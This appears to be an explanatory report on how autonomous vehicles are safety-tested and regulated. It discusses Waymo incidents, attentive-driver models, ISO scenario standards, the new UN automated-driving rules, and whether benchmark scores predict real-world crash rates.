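On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across a large part of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm what their sensors show. According to the company, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage produced so many requests at once that some cars waited too long for an answer and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service.

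A test can easily include a junction with broken traffic lights, as HiDrive does among its 94 situations, and these cars would probably have passed it. The failure came from many cars needing help at the same moment, which a benchmark that runs one car at a time can't reproduce. Reproducing it would require simulating the whole fleet, including the remote workers and their queue.

In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding emergency recovery plans for fleet-level failures to the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

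### A child in Santa Monica, January 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver in the same position would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation, partly to find out whether the car had been careful enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time.

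Waymo's comparison and NHTSA's question concern different parts of the drive. The comparison starts when the child appears and assumes both drivers are going the same speed. A slightly lower speed before that moment would have mattered a great deal, because braking distance is proportional to the square of speed. A car that slows from 17 mph to 6 mph could have stopped completely in the same distance from √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph. At 15 mph, the Waymo would have stopped short of the child if it had braked equally hard.

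Many tests, including ReactBench-AD and interPlan, contain a pedestrian who steps out suddenly. ReactBench-AD can't measure whether the car should already have slowed down, because the car's speed comes from the recording. A closed-loop test can measure this only if it starts early enough and gives the planner the clues a careful driver would use, such as a nearby school, the time of day and a row of stopped cars.

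### Testing against an attentive driver

The 14 mph figure came from NIEON, a model Waymo uses in development to represent a non-impaired driver with their eyes on the conflict. The model predicts when such a driver would react, based on how quickly the other road user's behaviour becomes surprising, and then how they would brake or steer.

Waymo collects conflict scenarios from crash records, its own driving and experts. It tests its software on them in simulation and on closed tracks, then compares the number and severity of its collisions with those of a model of an attentive human driver. This model is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes distracted.

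Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more informative, because a car that doesn't speed or run red lights won't start most of these crashes. In a related comparison on reconstructed fatal crashes, Waymo reported that its software avoided 75% and the attentive-driver model avoided 62.5%. If the model is right, paying attention would have prevented most of them, and the software's advantage over an attentive person is much smaller than over drivers in general.

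These tests have the same weakness as other collections of known conflicts. Waymo chooses the scenarios, and outsiders can't run its software on them. The result also depends on the reaction times in the model, which nobody can observe directly in a hypothetical crash.

### Standards for scenarios and hazards

Two international standards tell developers how to organise such tests. ISO 34502 is about selecting scenarios. It sorts them by what disturbs the driving:

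- perception, such as glare or a hidden pedestrian
- traffic, such as another car cutting in
- control of the vehicle, such as a slippery road or a gust of wind

The tester varies each scenario within reasonably foreseeable limits and checks whether the system avoids the collisions that a competent and careful human driver could have prevented. This gives a developer a reason to stop testing at some point, since no finite test can include everything. But the test might leave out a pedestrian thrown into the car's path from a few metres away, as neither foreseeable nor preventable, even though the Cruise case shows that the software can make such a crash worse.

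ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when the sensors and computers work as designed but the design can't cope with the situation. Waymo's failures with school buses and dark traffic signals were of this kind. The standard classifies situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers are supposed to reduce the known hazards by changing the system or restricting where it drives, and to look for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptably low.

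The known hazards correspond to the listed situations in the formula for crash risk, and the unknown ones to its remainder. A hard split or a constructed scenario mostly helps with known hazards. Adversarial searches and long periods of road driving can uncover unknown ones, though no standard provides a way to determine how many remain.

### The United Nations rules

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. Under these rules, a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must support this with a safety case, a structured argument that links safety claims to evidence.

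The different kinds of evidence enter at different points:

- Audits examine the manufacturer's safety management, from development through to operation on the road.
- Simulation can cover many more scenarios than physical tests can. The manufacturer must show that its simulators are credible and document the scope and limits of each.
- Track tests check the system's behaviour in a physical car. The authorities can also use them to confirm the manufacturer's results.
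- Road tests add traffic that nobody scripted.
- In-service monitoring starts once the cars are in use. Manufacturers must report critical and significant events, and the cars must record data that investigators can use.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. This makes sense for the long tail, because a fixed list of tests would soon become another benchmark that developers could optimise for. However, the outcome then depends heavily on how well assessors can judge a manufacturer's argument.

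Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, objected in February to using a hypothetical human driver as the standard without objective criteria for judging whether a system is as good. It also warned that safety cases could become self-attestations that nobody reviews. That risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly steps in after they are on the road. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment of safety cases and compulsory mileage reporting. Mileage reporting would be an improvement that adds little burden, since IIHS cannot calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo without that data.

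The details of the draft are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that experts at a meeting in May discussed whether the definition of "other road user" should include animals. Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The question was partly one of wording, since the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but such definitions can decide which scenarios a manufacturer has to test.

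### When the rules take effect

The forum adopted two versions of the rules, under separate international agreements. The global technical regulation was formally established on 24 June. The countries that voted for it, including the United States and China, are expected to start bringing it into their own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country can adopt all or part of such a regulation, or give written notice that it can't. The vote therefore didn't change what Waymo must do in the United States.

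The other version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It was not in force at the start of December 2026, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules would probably enter into force about a month after the article appeared. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

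Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to get European Union approval for driverless vehicles for specific uses, but only in small series, according to Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019* (2026). In March, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removed the limit on numbers for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself without anyone inside, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) explains. Parking is a sensible place to start, because speeds are low and a car can usually just stop when its system is uncertain. Removing the limit for parking offers little evidence about how the EU will judge robotaxis in city traffic.

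### Do benchmark scores predict crashes?

None of the benchmark papers described so far relates planners' scores to crashes on real roads. At most, they compare one simulated score with another, as Cao and colleagues did for navhard. There is therefore no measured basis for converting, for example, a five-point gain on Test14-hard into a number of crashes avoided.

One reason is that the two kinds of evidence come from different systems. The planners on the public leaderboards are mostly research models that don't drive a fleet, while robotaxi companies generally don't publish benchmark scores for their deployed software. Waymo's cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers, yet the six released planners that LaWanle tested passed only 36% of simple turns. These results don't conflict, but neither can be used to predict how the other system would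 perform.

Simulated crash rates alone don't close the gap. *TeraSim* (2025) reports that the planning module of Autoware.Universe, the open-source driving system in Liu and colleagues' tests, crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 simulated miles, about 2,000 times the human rate it gives of 1.86 crashes per million miles. That human figure seems to count each crash once. According to Waymo's hub, a fleet's rate counts every crash involving one of its vehicles, so it should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile. For the United States in 2022 this was 3.3 per million miles, which would reduce the ratio to about 1,300. The planner is far worse than a human driver either way, but an error of this size would reverse many comparisons between a good robotaxi and a person. *TeraSim* also doesn't check its estimate against Autoware's crashes on real roads.

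A robotaxi company could test whether scores on hard cases predict crash rates by scoring each software release on a fixed set of cases and comparing the scores with the releases' crash rates. This would take a very long time if the company counted only injury crashes. At Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the company would need about 70 million miles with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a release that halves the rate. For the same chance of detecting a 20% reduction, it would need about 530 million miles with each version, nearly twice Waymo's total so far.

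Minor collisions and near misses happen more often, so counting them would produce an answer sooner. But researchers would have to show that these events predict injuries, because a release could reduce minor collisions without getting any better at avoiding serious crashes.
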